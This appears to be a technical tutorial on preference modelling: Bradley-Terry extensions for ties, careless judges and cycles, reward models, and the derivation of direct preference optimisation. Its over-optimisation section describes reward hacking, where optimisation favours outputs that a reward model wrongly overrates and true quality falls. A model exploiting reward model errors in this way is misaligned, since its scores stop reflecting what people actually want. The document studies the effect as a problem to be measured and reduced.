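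Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model, like the adviser, switches between several consistent orderings. When they allowed up to five orderings, they predicted unseen pairs at least as well as with a single ordering in most cases. The orderings need not reflect different values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of 50 in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Multiple orderings also do not explain every result. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering in three of the four tasks but still failed the transitivity test, so either its violations were small or they had some other cause.

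### The red bus and the blue bus

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a probability of one third. But the commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, which would raise the odds of the car against the red bus to 2 to 1.

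The commuter is split 50–50 between each pair of options (car, red bus and blue bus), so a Bradley-Terry model with three equal strengths fits the paired comparisons exactly. The example shows that strengths estimated from pairs can give wrong predictions when people choose from a larger set. If a user sees nine nearly identical images and one different image, all of equal strength, Luce's rule gives the different one a 10% chance, but many users might pick it half the time. The same problem arises in reverse when annotators choose the best of several outputs and a developer splits their choice into pairs.

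If the blue bus has slightly softer seats, the model mispredicts even choices between two options, as it does with the misspelt essay. The commuter nearly always takes the blue bus over the red one but is still about evenly split between the car and either bus.

### Carelessness looks like indifference

In the model, a judge chooses inconsistently only when the items' scores are close. But a judge who picks each of two answers half the time may find them equally good, may have a strong preference that changes from day to day, or may not be reading them.

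Suppose a judge's considered preferences among answers A, B and C follow the strengths 4 : 2 : 1, but the judge answers half of all comparisons at random. The judge then picks A over B 58% of the time, B over C 58% and A over C 65%. The best-fitting strengths, about 1.9 : 1.4 : 1, match all three percentages to within half a percentage point. The fitted order is right, but the judge appears to see little difference between the answers, and no realistic amount of data on these three pairs would reveal the mistake.

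Chawla and colleagues separate the two explanations by adding a term for random answers, which they take from earlier work on games and social hierarchies:

P(i beats j) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where α is the share of comparisons that the judge decides by a coin flip. They included it because language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. With α at one half, no item can win more than 75% of the time, however good it is. Under the ordinary model, the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Very unequal pairs therefore distinguish a careless judge from an indifferent one, and this is one reason to include test pairs with obvious answers.

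Changing preferences are harder to detect. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe made up to 15 choices between each pair of five items. Their choices were unstable but consistent with a ranking at each moment. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such choices would make the items seem close in value.

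### Judges who would call it a tie

The formula has two outcomes, so a judge who sees no difference must still choose. If the judge picks at random, a result near 50% reasonably represents a tie. But many annotation tools offer a "no preference" button, and the model cannot represent those answers.

The statistician Roger Davidson added one in 1970:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(i and j tie) = 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

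The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives back the Bradley-Terry model. With ν = 2, evenly matched items tie half the time. For A and C, with strengths of 4 and 1, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2√(4 × 1) = 9, so A wins with probability 4/9, C wins with probability 1/9 and they tie with probability 4/9. The odds of A winning rather than C are still 4 to 1. Davidson wanted this property because it preserves Luce's axiom when the judge can also declare a tie.

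Rao and Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967, in which a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. With the threshold set so that equal items again tie half the time, A beats C 57% of the time and C beats A 8%, so A's odds among decisive answers are more than 7 to 1. If Davidson's extension is right, discarding ties still gives the correct strengths, though with less precision, but if Rao and Kupper's is right, it exaggerates the differences.

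Discarding close pairs is common practice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar responses before training with DPO. When Chen and colleagues added near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling one response in each as the winner, performance fell in translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO built on either tie formula could use those pairs without this drop in performance. However, the researchers identified ties from small gaps in automatic scores, so their results do not show which formula better describes human judges.

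### Giving each response a vector

The Bradley-Terry model can handle ties and careless answers with only an extra parameter, but it can't represent a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, without giving up the single score for each response. One option is a network that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but the number of passes needed to compare K responses grows with K², and its prediction may depend on which response comes first.

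Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that reads each response once and gives it a vector. In the simplest version, response i has two coordinates, (aᵢ, bᵢ), and

P(i beats j) = σ(λ(aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ))

where λ is a scale that the network computes from the prompt. Swapping i and j changes the sign of the expression in brackets, as it does for a difference in scores. Larger versions use several pairs of coordinates, each with its own λ, and add up the results. If every response has the same second coordinate, the expression depends only on the difference between the first coordinates, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

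The vectors have length 1, so each response is a point on a circle and the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from i to j. A response beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so with λ = 0.8 each of these wins has probability σ(0.693), or about two thirds, which reproduces the 20–10 cycle.

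To test this, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria. For example, they might label A better than B for honesty, B better than C for helpfulness, and C better than A for honesty. The table gives accuracy on these cycles and on two general benchmarks. The task in RewardBench is mostly to pick the better of two responses, and in RewardBench 2 it is mostly to pick the best of four. The RewardBench 2 results come from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Where researchers tried several vector lengths, the table shows the best result.

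| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed cycles, Gemma-2B | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% |

The first row confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that a more general model is needed. Any ranking gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could not have scored above 67%, and the cycles exist only because the labels switch criteria from pair to pair. The seven-point gain on RewardBench is more impressive, but it shrinks to about one point with the larger base model and almost disappears on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a chatbot. The general preference model led to higher raw win rates, but also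 to longer answers. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge and win rates corrected for length, it did worse than Bradley-Terry in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues also found that with two coordinates, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because a response can only beat those in the half-circle ahead of it and a cycle goes all the way round. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number, there is still some cycle that no response can beat in full. They therefore add an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the vector term. This hybrid beat the better of the two older models by 1.2 points with Gemma-2B and 0.9 with Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are small, and in one configuration, removing a supposedly useful component raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

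### What is lost without a single score

A score lets developers sort any number of responses, keep the best one and train a generator to raise the average score. When preferences form a cycle, there is no best response, and how good A is depends on which response it is compared with. Training then has to aim for a policy that no other policy beats on average, instead of a high score. Such a policy always exists, but it may have to choose among several responses at random. For the 20–10 cycle, it produces A, B and C a third of the time each.

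To train towards this goal, Zhang and colleagues score each response by its average log-odds of winning against the policy's current outputs. The score is again a single number, but it changes as the policy changes. If the policy mostly produces B, then A has the highest score. Once the policy has moved to A, C has the highest score, and once it has moved to C, B does. Training could therefore keep cycling through the three responses, and their convergence guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the last one.

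## Reward models: scoring outputs that were never compared

Most developers accept these limits and keep a single score per output. They face a different problem. The fitting methods described so far give scores only to items that judges have compared, and a generator produces new outputs every time it runs. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry formula does not change:

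P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

For text, the function is usually a language model with a new last layer. The original layer turns the network's internal summary of a text into a probability for each possible next token. The new layer, called the scalar head, turns that summary into a single number. Developers often start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so it can process replies competently when preference training begins. Reward models for images work the same way, but take the picture or its latent as input.

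### One training step

Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss, which for one pair is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the preferred output and y₋ the rejected one. This is the log-likelihood from earlier with its sign reversed. If p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the judge's actual choice, a training step moves the network's weights in the direction

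(1 − p) × (∇r(x, y₊) − ∇r(x, y₋))

where ∇r is the change in the weights that raises an output's score fastest. The step raises the preferred output's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the factor 1 − p determines how strongly.

Suppose the network summarises each reply by two numbers, accuracy and length, and the scalar head adds them with a weight of 1 each. In one pair, the replies are equally long and the preferred one is 2 units more accurate. In another, they are equally accurate and the preferred one is 2 units shorter, so the model wrongly scores the longer reply higher. The table shows one training step on both pairs with a learning rate of 0.5.

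| | More accurate reply preferred | Shorter reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference before | +2 | −2 |
| p before | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Factor 1 − p | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Change in the head | accuracy weight +0.12 | length weight −0.88 |
| p after | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The wrongly ranked pair changes the head about seven times as much as the other. This is useful if the judge was right, but a misclick has the same large effect, because nothing in the loss distinguishes a wrong label from a correct one that the network hasn't yet learned.

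### Pairs that appear only once

The same step lowered the score of every other long reply, including replies that nobody has compared. Reward models depend on this generalisation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 chatbots had each been compared more than 26,000 times on average. In a typical preference dataset, each reply appears in only one comparison. Fitting a separate score to each reply would not work, because no finite scores would fit best and nothing would link one pair to the next. Replies from different pairs can be compared only through features they share.

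Networks don't always learn the right features. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a 2026 study, Bradley-Terry reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses ranked only about 61% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers also tried adding pairs implied by transitivity, so that if a scientist preferred hypothesis 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, the training data also included 1 over 3. Accuracy then reached nearly 90% on the training pairs but was below 60% on new pairs, because the networks had largely memorised the hypotheses.

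Reward models can also generalise poorly far from their training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses reward models to score answers to the question of what the greatest thing, person or concept ever is, and compares the scores with rankings by users of the website EloEverything. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.29, which means that the models and the users put about 64 of every 100 pairs in the same order on average. The users also saw images, which may explain part of the gap, but the reward models disagreed with one another as well.

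Sun and colleagues proved that learning from sparse pairs can work in principle. They assume that a true score exists, that it varies smoothly with the network's summary of the prompt and reply, and that very lopsided comparisons are rare. A suitable network that comes close to minimising the loss will then recover the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons n grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks as

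n^(−a/(a + d))

where d is the number of dimensions in the summary and a is larger for smoother scores. With a = 4 and d = 2,000, halving the bound would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as much data. The theorem therefore can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of pairs. A likely reason is that preferences depend on far fewer than 2,000 directions in the summary.

### Order consistency and the classifier alternative

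Bradley-Terry training fits a reward model to the probability of each choice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it should give the truly better of any two outputs the higher score. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a generator produces N outputs and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same selection as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

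When training maximises an average score, the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose a chatbot can give a safe reply that scores 1, or attempt an ambitious one that scores 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The ambitious option is better, with an average of 1.5. If the safe reply scored 2 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the safe reply would be better. Reinforcement learning can involve such choices.

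Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method for when only the order of the scores matters. They split each pair, label the preferred reply 1 and the rejected reply 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single reply. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees.

They compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using two datasets of conversations and six language models' summaries of the text. Each reward model had to select the best of 500 replies. Classifiers selected better replies overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing replies to different prompts also helped, mainly because two replies to the same prompt were often about equally good.

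An existing reward model supplied all the labels, with simulated errors in 5% to 38% of them. Real judges may make less random errors, and comparing a recipe with an answer about tax law may be much harder for them than for a reward model.

### Predicting a range of ratings

A single score can't distinguish a reply of uncertain quality from one that is reliably average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives each reply a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It needs no scalar head, because the language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 serve as the distribution once they are rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of a preference is then

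P(A beats B) = Σₛ P(A is rated s) × P(B is rated below s)

Suppose A is equally likely to be rated 8 or 4, and B is certain to be rated 6. Both have an average rating of 6, and A beats B half the time, but the predicted distributions still show that A is the riskier reply. If the ratings were continuous and followed Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape, the formula would reduce to Bradley-Terry, by the same argument as for noisy utilities.

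The researchers also added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the training pairs and trained the model to keep the corresponding ratings within 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. This gives the scale a fixed meaning, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Training the same network with the Bradley-Terry loss instead, which is a fairer test of the likelihood, lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. But on the only benchmark made up of human preferences, a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters had the highest accuracy, at 68.3%, while the ordinal models scored between 61.1% and 65.3%. The models differ in base model and training data, but this result provides no evidence that ordinal ratings predict people's choices better.

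### Judges that reason before deciding

Language models often solve problems more reliably if they write out their reasoning first, and a reward model can also do this before scoring a reply. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, prompt a model to assess one reply in writing and then ask it a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" replaces the reply's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula.

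The dataset records which reply the judge preferred but contains no reasoning, so the reasoning is an unobserved variable. The likelihood has to average over everything the model might have written:

P(y₊ beats y₋) = E[q₊] / (E[q₊] + E[q₋])

Here q is the probability of "Yes" after one piece of reasoning, and E is the average over possible pieces of reasoning. The result is a ratio of expectations, which differs from the average of the ratios. Suppose q for the preferred reply is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, depending on the reasoning, and q for the rejected reply is always 0.3. The formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. Computing the preference probability for each piece of reasoning and then averaging gives (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

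Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient by sampling four pieces of reasoning per reply. Training makes reasoning that led to a high q more likely for the preferred reply and less likely for the rejected one. The factor 1 − p from the ordinary loss multiplies the whole update. Earlier methods gave the model a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the judge's and 0 otherwise.

The table averages their results over four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

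| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasoning | 67.9% | 59.5% | 79.6% |
| Reasoning, reward of 1 or 0 for comparing two replies | 63.6% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4% | 61.4% | 84.7% |

The new method beat ordinary Bradley-Terry in all 12 combinations of model and task. Each test had at most 1,000 pairs, so a gain of one or two points in a single combination could be chance, but gains in all 12 probably aren't. Removing the factor 1 − p lowered one model's accuracy in mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from focusing on wrongly ranked pairs. The method's main drawback is that it is slow, since the model may write up to 1,000 tokens about every reply it scores.

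### How often reward models agree with people

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the test. *WildReward* (2026) lists a public model with 27 billion parameters that scores 94.3% on RewardBench but only 63.6% on a benchmark of human preferences. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted the answer that people chose in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one did so in 72% to 88%, excluding ties. Both did best in mathematics, where one answer is more likely to be simply wrong.

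People don't agree perfectly either. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), two people comparing legal answers with a rubric agreed about 80% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and favoured the same side in only 68% of 75 cases.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) provides both figures for the same kind of data. Experts who compared long research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and a model trained on their choices reached 65.7% on held-out pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for the model, but the true limit could be higher. Consider two extreme cases that both produce 71.4% agreement:

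- About 43% of pairs have an obvious winner and experts decide the rest by coin flip. A perfect model would then match one expert's choice 71.4% of the time.
- Every pair is equally hard, and each expert has an 83% chance of choosing the better report. A perfect model would match one expert's choice 83% of the time.

The model is therefore between 6 and 17 points short of the best possible result. If every pair is equally hard, 17% of individual labels are wrong, above the 10% at which Bradley-Terry lost its advantage over classifiers in Sun and colleagues' simulations.

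Reward models make errors even on pairs with a clear answer, and disagreement between people can't explain those errors. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests video reward models on pairs in which one video has a deliberate fault. People chose correctly 84% to 100% of the time and beat the best reward model on every type of fault. For two faults that involve reused frames, the median reward model did worse than chance, at 39.8% and 47.7%, while people scored 93% and 100%.

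*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses text questions with verifiable answers for its best-of-four test. The best model scored 84.1%, but only 66.3% when checking whether replies followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies selected by best-of-16 sampling. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse ones, mainly when they started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the chatbot.

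### Over-optimisation

Accuracy on sampled pairs measures performance on typical outputs, but best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning search for the outputs with the highest scores, which are disproportionately ones the reward model overrates.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. A generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but it contains a feature that the reward model wrongly favours. The reward model scores the three outputs 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, respectively. If two different outputs are drawn at random, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. The table shows what happens when the reward model is used to select the best of N outputs.

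| N | Average score of the selected output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few samples helps because it mostly avoids the mediocre output. With 100 samples, the rare bad output almost always appears at least once, and the reward model scores it highest.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, and then optimised a generator against the smaller models. As the generator's KL divergence from its starting point increased, the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of that divergence and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

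The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every output too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. It also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common.

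More preference data delays the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true improvement, measured in standard deviations of the true score:

√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the starting generator, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting generator can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If pM is 1,000, K reaches the logarithm at about 7.6, where the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.5.

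Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest gold score reached through best-of-N sampling grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), but M fitted badly (0.571). The trend persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels. They have not tested it with human judges, whose errors may be more systematic.

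Developers can also collect new comparisons as the generator changes, so that the reward model learns about the outputs it has started to overrate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

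## Deriving direct preference optimisation from Bradley-Terry

Each round of retraining on fresh comparisons adds to an already long procedure, since it requires fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace both stages. The derivation starts from the goal of reinforcement learning. The next step is to find the policy that would achieve this goal, and the last is to fit that policy to the judge's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

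### The objective

For a prompt x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and p_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. (Most papers write the policy as π, which is also the usual symbol for a strength.) The aim is to maximise

J = Σ p(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over every possible output. The first sum is the average score of the policy's outputs, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. In training, J is an average over many prompts, but the policy can have a different distribution for each prompt, so it is enough to find the best distribution for one.

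In the running example, answers A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so their scores are 1.386, 0.693 and 0. Suppose that the reference model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the worst answer is the most common. With beta at 1, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average score | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (no change) | 0.485 | 0 | 0.485 |
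| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 1.386 | 1.609 | −0.223 |
| 0.421, 0.316, 0.263 | 0.803 | 0.161 | 0.642 |

Always answering A earns the highest average score, but the penalty more than cancels it. No policy does better than the third.

### The optimal policy

To see why, write the score as β ln exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the same number because the logarithm undoes the exponential. The two sums then combine into one:

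J = −β Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / (p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Call their total Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by this normalising sum gives a proper distribution:

p_opt(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The denominator in J is therefore Z(x) p_opt(y|x). Since Z(x) is the same for every output and the policy's probabilities sum to 1, its logarithm comes out of the sum:

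J = β ln Z(x) − β KL(p‖p_opt)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 and so

−KL(p‖p_opt) = Σ p ln (p_opt/p) ≤ Σ (p_opt − p) = 1 − 1 = 0

with equality only when the two distributions match. J is therefore largest when the policy equals p_opt, and its maximum is β ln Z(x).

With beta at 1, exp(r) is the answer's strength, so the optimal policy is proportional to each reference probability times that strength. The products are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 gives 0.421, 0.316 and 0.263, the third policy in the table. Its J is ln 1.9, or 0.642.

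With beta at 2, the multipliers are 2, 1.414 and 1, the square roots of the strengths. The sum is now 1.324 and the optimal policy is 0.302, 0.320 and 0.378. The heavier penalty keeps C the most common answer even though it has the lowest strength.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but had trouble using it because Z(x) sums over every output the generator could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 500 tokens.

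### From the policy back to the score

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln p_opt(y|x) = ln p_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β ln [p_opt(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

An output's score is beta times its log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every output to that prompt. The example confirms this for both values of beta:

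| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Log-ratio with beta at 1 | 0.744 | 0.051 | −0.642 |
| Log-ratio with beta at 2 | 0.412 | 0.066 | −0.281 |
| Twice the log-ratio with beta at 2 | 0.825 | 0.131 | −0.562 |

When beta is 1, neighbouring log-ratios differ by 0.693, as the scores do. When beta is 2, they differ by half as much, and multiplying them by beta restores the 0.693 gap. Adding ln 1.9 to the second row, or 2 ln 1.324 to the last row, recovers the original scores.

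### The normalising sum cancels

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. For outputs y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, that difference is

β ln [p_opt(y₁|x) / p_ref(y₁|x)] + β ln Z(x) − β ln [p_opt(y₂|x) / p_ref(y₂|x)] − β ln Z(x)

The two terms containing Z(x) cancel, which leaves

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β ln [p_opt(y₁|x) / p_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln [p_opt(y₂|x) / p_ref(y₂|x)])

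With beta at 1, the difference between A and C is 0.744 + 0.642 = 1.386. The logistic function turns this into 0.8, which matches A's 24 wins in 30.

### The loss

Nobody knows the optimal policy in advance, because nobody knows the scores. But the last formula relates it to the judge's choices, so maximum likelihood can estimate it from them. DPO puts the trainable policy p in place of p_opt and minimises

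L = −ln σ(β ln [p(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x)] − β ln [p(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x)])

averaged over the preference pairs. This is the reward model's pairwise logistic loss with beta times the log-ratio as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward.

Only the loss in this derivation needs an explicit density. The earlier algebra only requires the probabilities to exist, but the loss requires the values that the policy and the reference model assign to two particular outputs. Language models can compute these values, and developers can store the reference model's because they never change. Implicit generators can't compute them, so a later section covers what researchers use instead.

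Ideally, the judge compares outputs that the reference model generated. For public datasets whose source model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred outputs and used it as the reference model.

### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the reference model is frozen, so a training step moves the policy's weights in the direction

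β × (1 − P) × (∇ln p(y₊|x) − ∇ln p(y₋|x))

where P is the probability that the current implicit scores give to the judge's actual choice. The first gradient raises the preferred output's probability and the second lowers the rejected one's. As in reward model training, the factor 1 − P gives the most weight to wrongly ranked pairs.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the weight in this form. Rafailov and colleagues give an equivalent expression in their main text but swap the two outputs in their appendix. Implementing the appendix version would put the most weight on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

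At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and P is one half for every pair, even though the policy produces C more often than A. The implicit score measures how far the policy has moved an output's probability from the reference model's, not how likely the policy is to produce that output. After training with beta at 2, the optimal policy still produces C most often, although its log-ratios rank A first.

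For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, training stops when each answer's expected wins equal its observed wins, which is the same condition as for fitting the scores directly. In the running example's 90 comparisons, A wins 44, B wins 30 and C wins 16, while each is expected to win 30 at the start. The first step therefore raises A's number, lowers C's and leaves B's unchanged. With beta at 1, training ends with probabilities of 0.421 for A, 0.316 for B and 0.263 for C, the same policy that reinforcement learning would reach with the correct scores.

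Without the weight, training keeps forcing down the rejected output's probability long after the policy ranks the pair correctly, and a log-probability has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a method of this kind. When they asked the resulting model to summarise posts, it mostly repeated the word "when".

Beta also determines how much the policy has to change. If a judge prefers A to C by 4 to 1, the optimal policy with beta at 1 multiplies the odds of A over C by four. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the policy in the example would answer A more than 99.8% of the time.

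### Scores that lead to the same policy

Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, and if every comparison involves a single prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two scoring functions r and r′ equivalent if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f that depends on the prompt alone. They prove two lemmas:

- Equivalent scoring functions give the same preference probabilities, because f(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.
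- Equivalent scoring functions have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies both p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so their ratio stays the same.

The first lemma implies that no amount of comparison data can identify the true reward function within its equivalence class, but the second implies that this doesn't matter for training.

Their theorem states that every class contains a function of the form β ln [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] for some policy p, if β is positive and the reference model gives every output a probability above zero. They prove this by subtracting β ln Z(x) from any member of the class. They also show that each class has only one such function. If policies p and p′ both produced one, then p′(y|x) would equal p(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Both policies' probabilities must sum to 1, so f(x) must be zero.

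DPO therefore fixes the arbitrary constant by convention, as Bradley and Terry did by making the strengths sum to 1. With beta at 1, DPO makes the average strength of the reference model's outputs equal 1. In the example, the strengths become 2.11, 1.05 and 0.53, which average 1 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Log-ratios used as scores can therefore represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. But the theorem assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and the next section covers what happens when this and other assumptions fail.

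### Why absolute scores would break the derivation

The cancellation works because the judge compares two outputs to the same prompt. Consider a judge who sees one answer at a time and accepts it with probability σ(r(x, y)). For answer B, this is σ(0.693), or about 67%. In terms of the policy, the probability is

σ(β ln [p_opt(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x))

and there is no second score to cancel the last term. Leaving it out would give σ(0.051), or 51%. The correct figure requires an estimate of Z(x), a sum over every possible output, for each prompt.

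Comparisons between outputs for different prompts have a similar problem, because β ln Z(x₁) and β ln Z(x₂) are generally different. Sun and colleagues found such comparisons useful for training reward models, but the DPO loss cannot use them.

The derivation extends to other models in which only differences between scores matter. For Thurstone's model, the only change is to replace σ with Φ. Both formulas for ties depend on the ratio of two strengths, so Chen and colleagues could build a version of DPO on each. Rafailov and colleagues extended the loss to full rankings, treating a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on.

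### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments used language models with up to 6 billion parameters and compared DPO mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this task.

In the first, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to write positive continuations of film review openings. They used a sentiment classifier as the judge, so they knew the true score of every output. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs. DPO achieved the highest average score at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO that could use the classifier directly. Both methods maximise the same objective, so PPO's lower score must have come from its optimisation or tuning.

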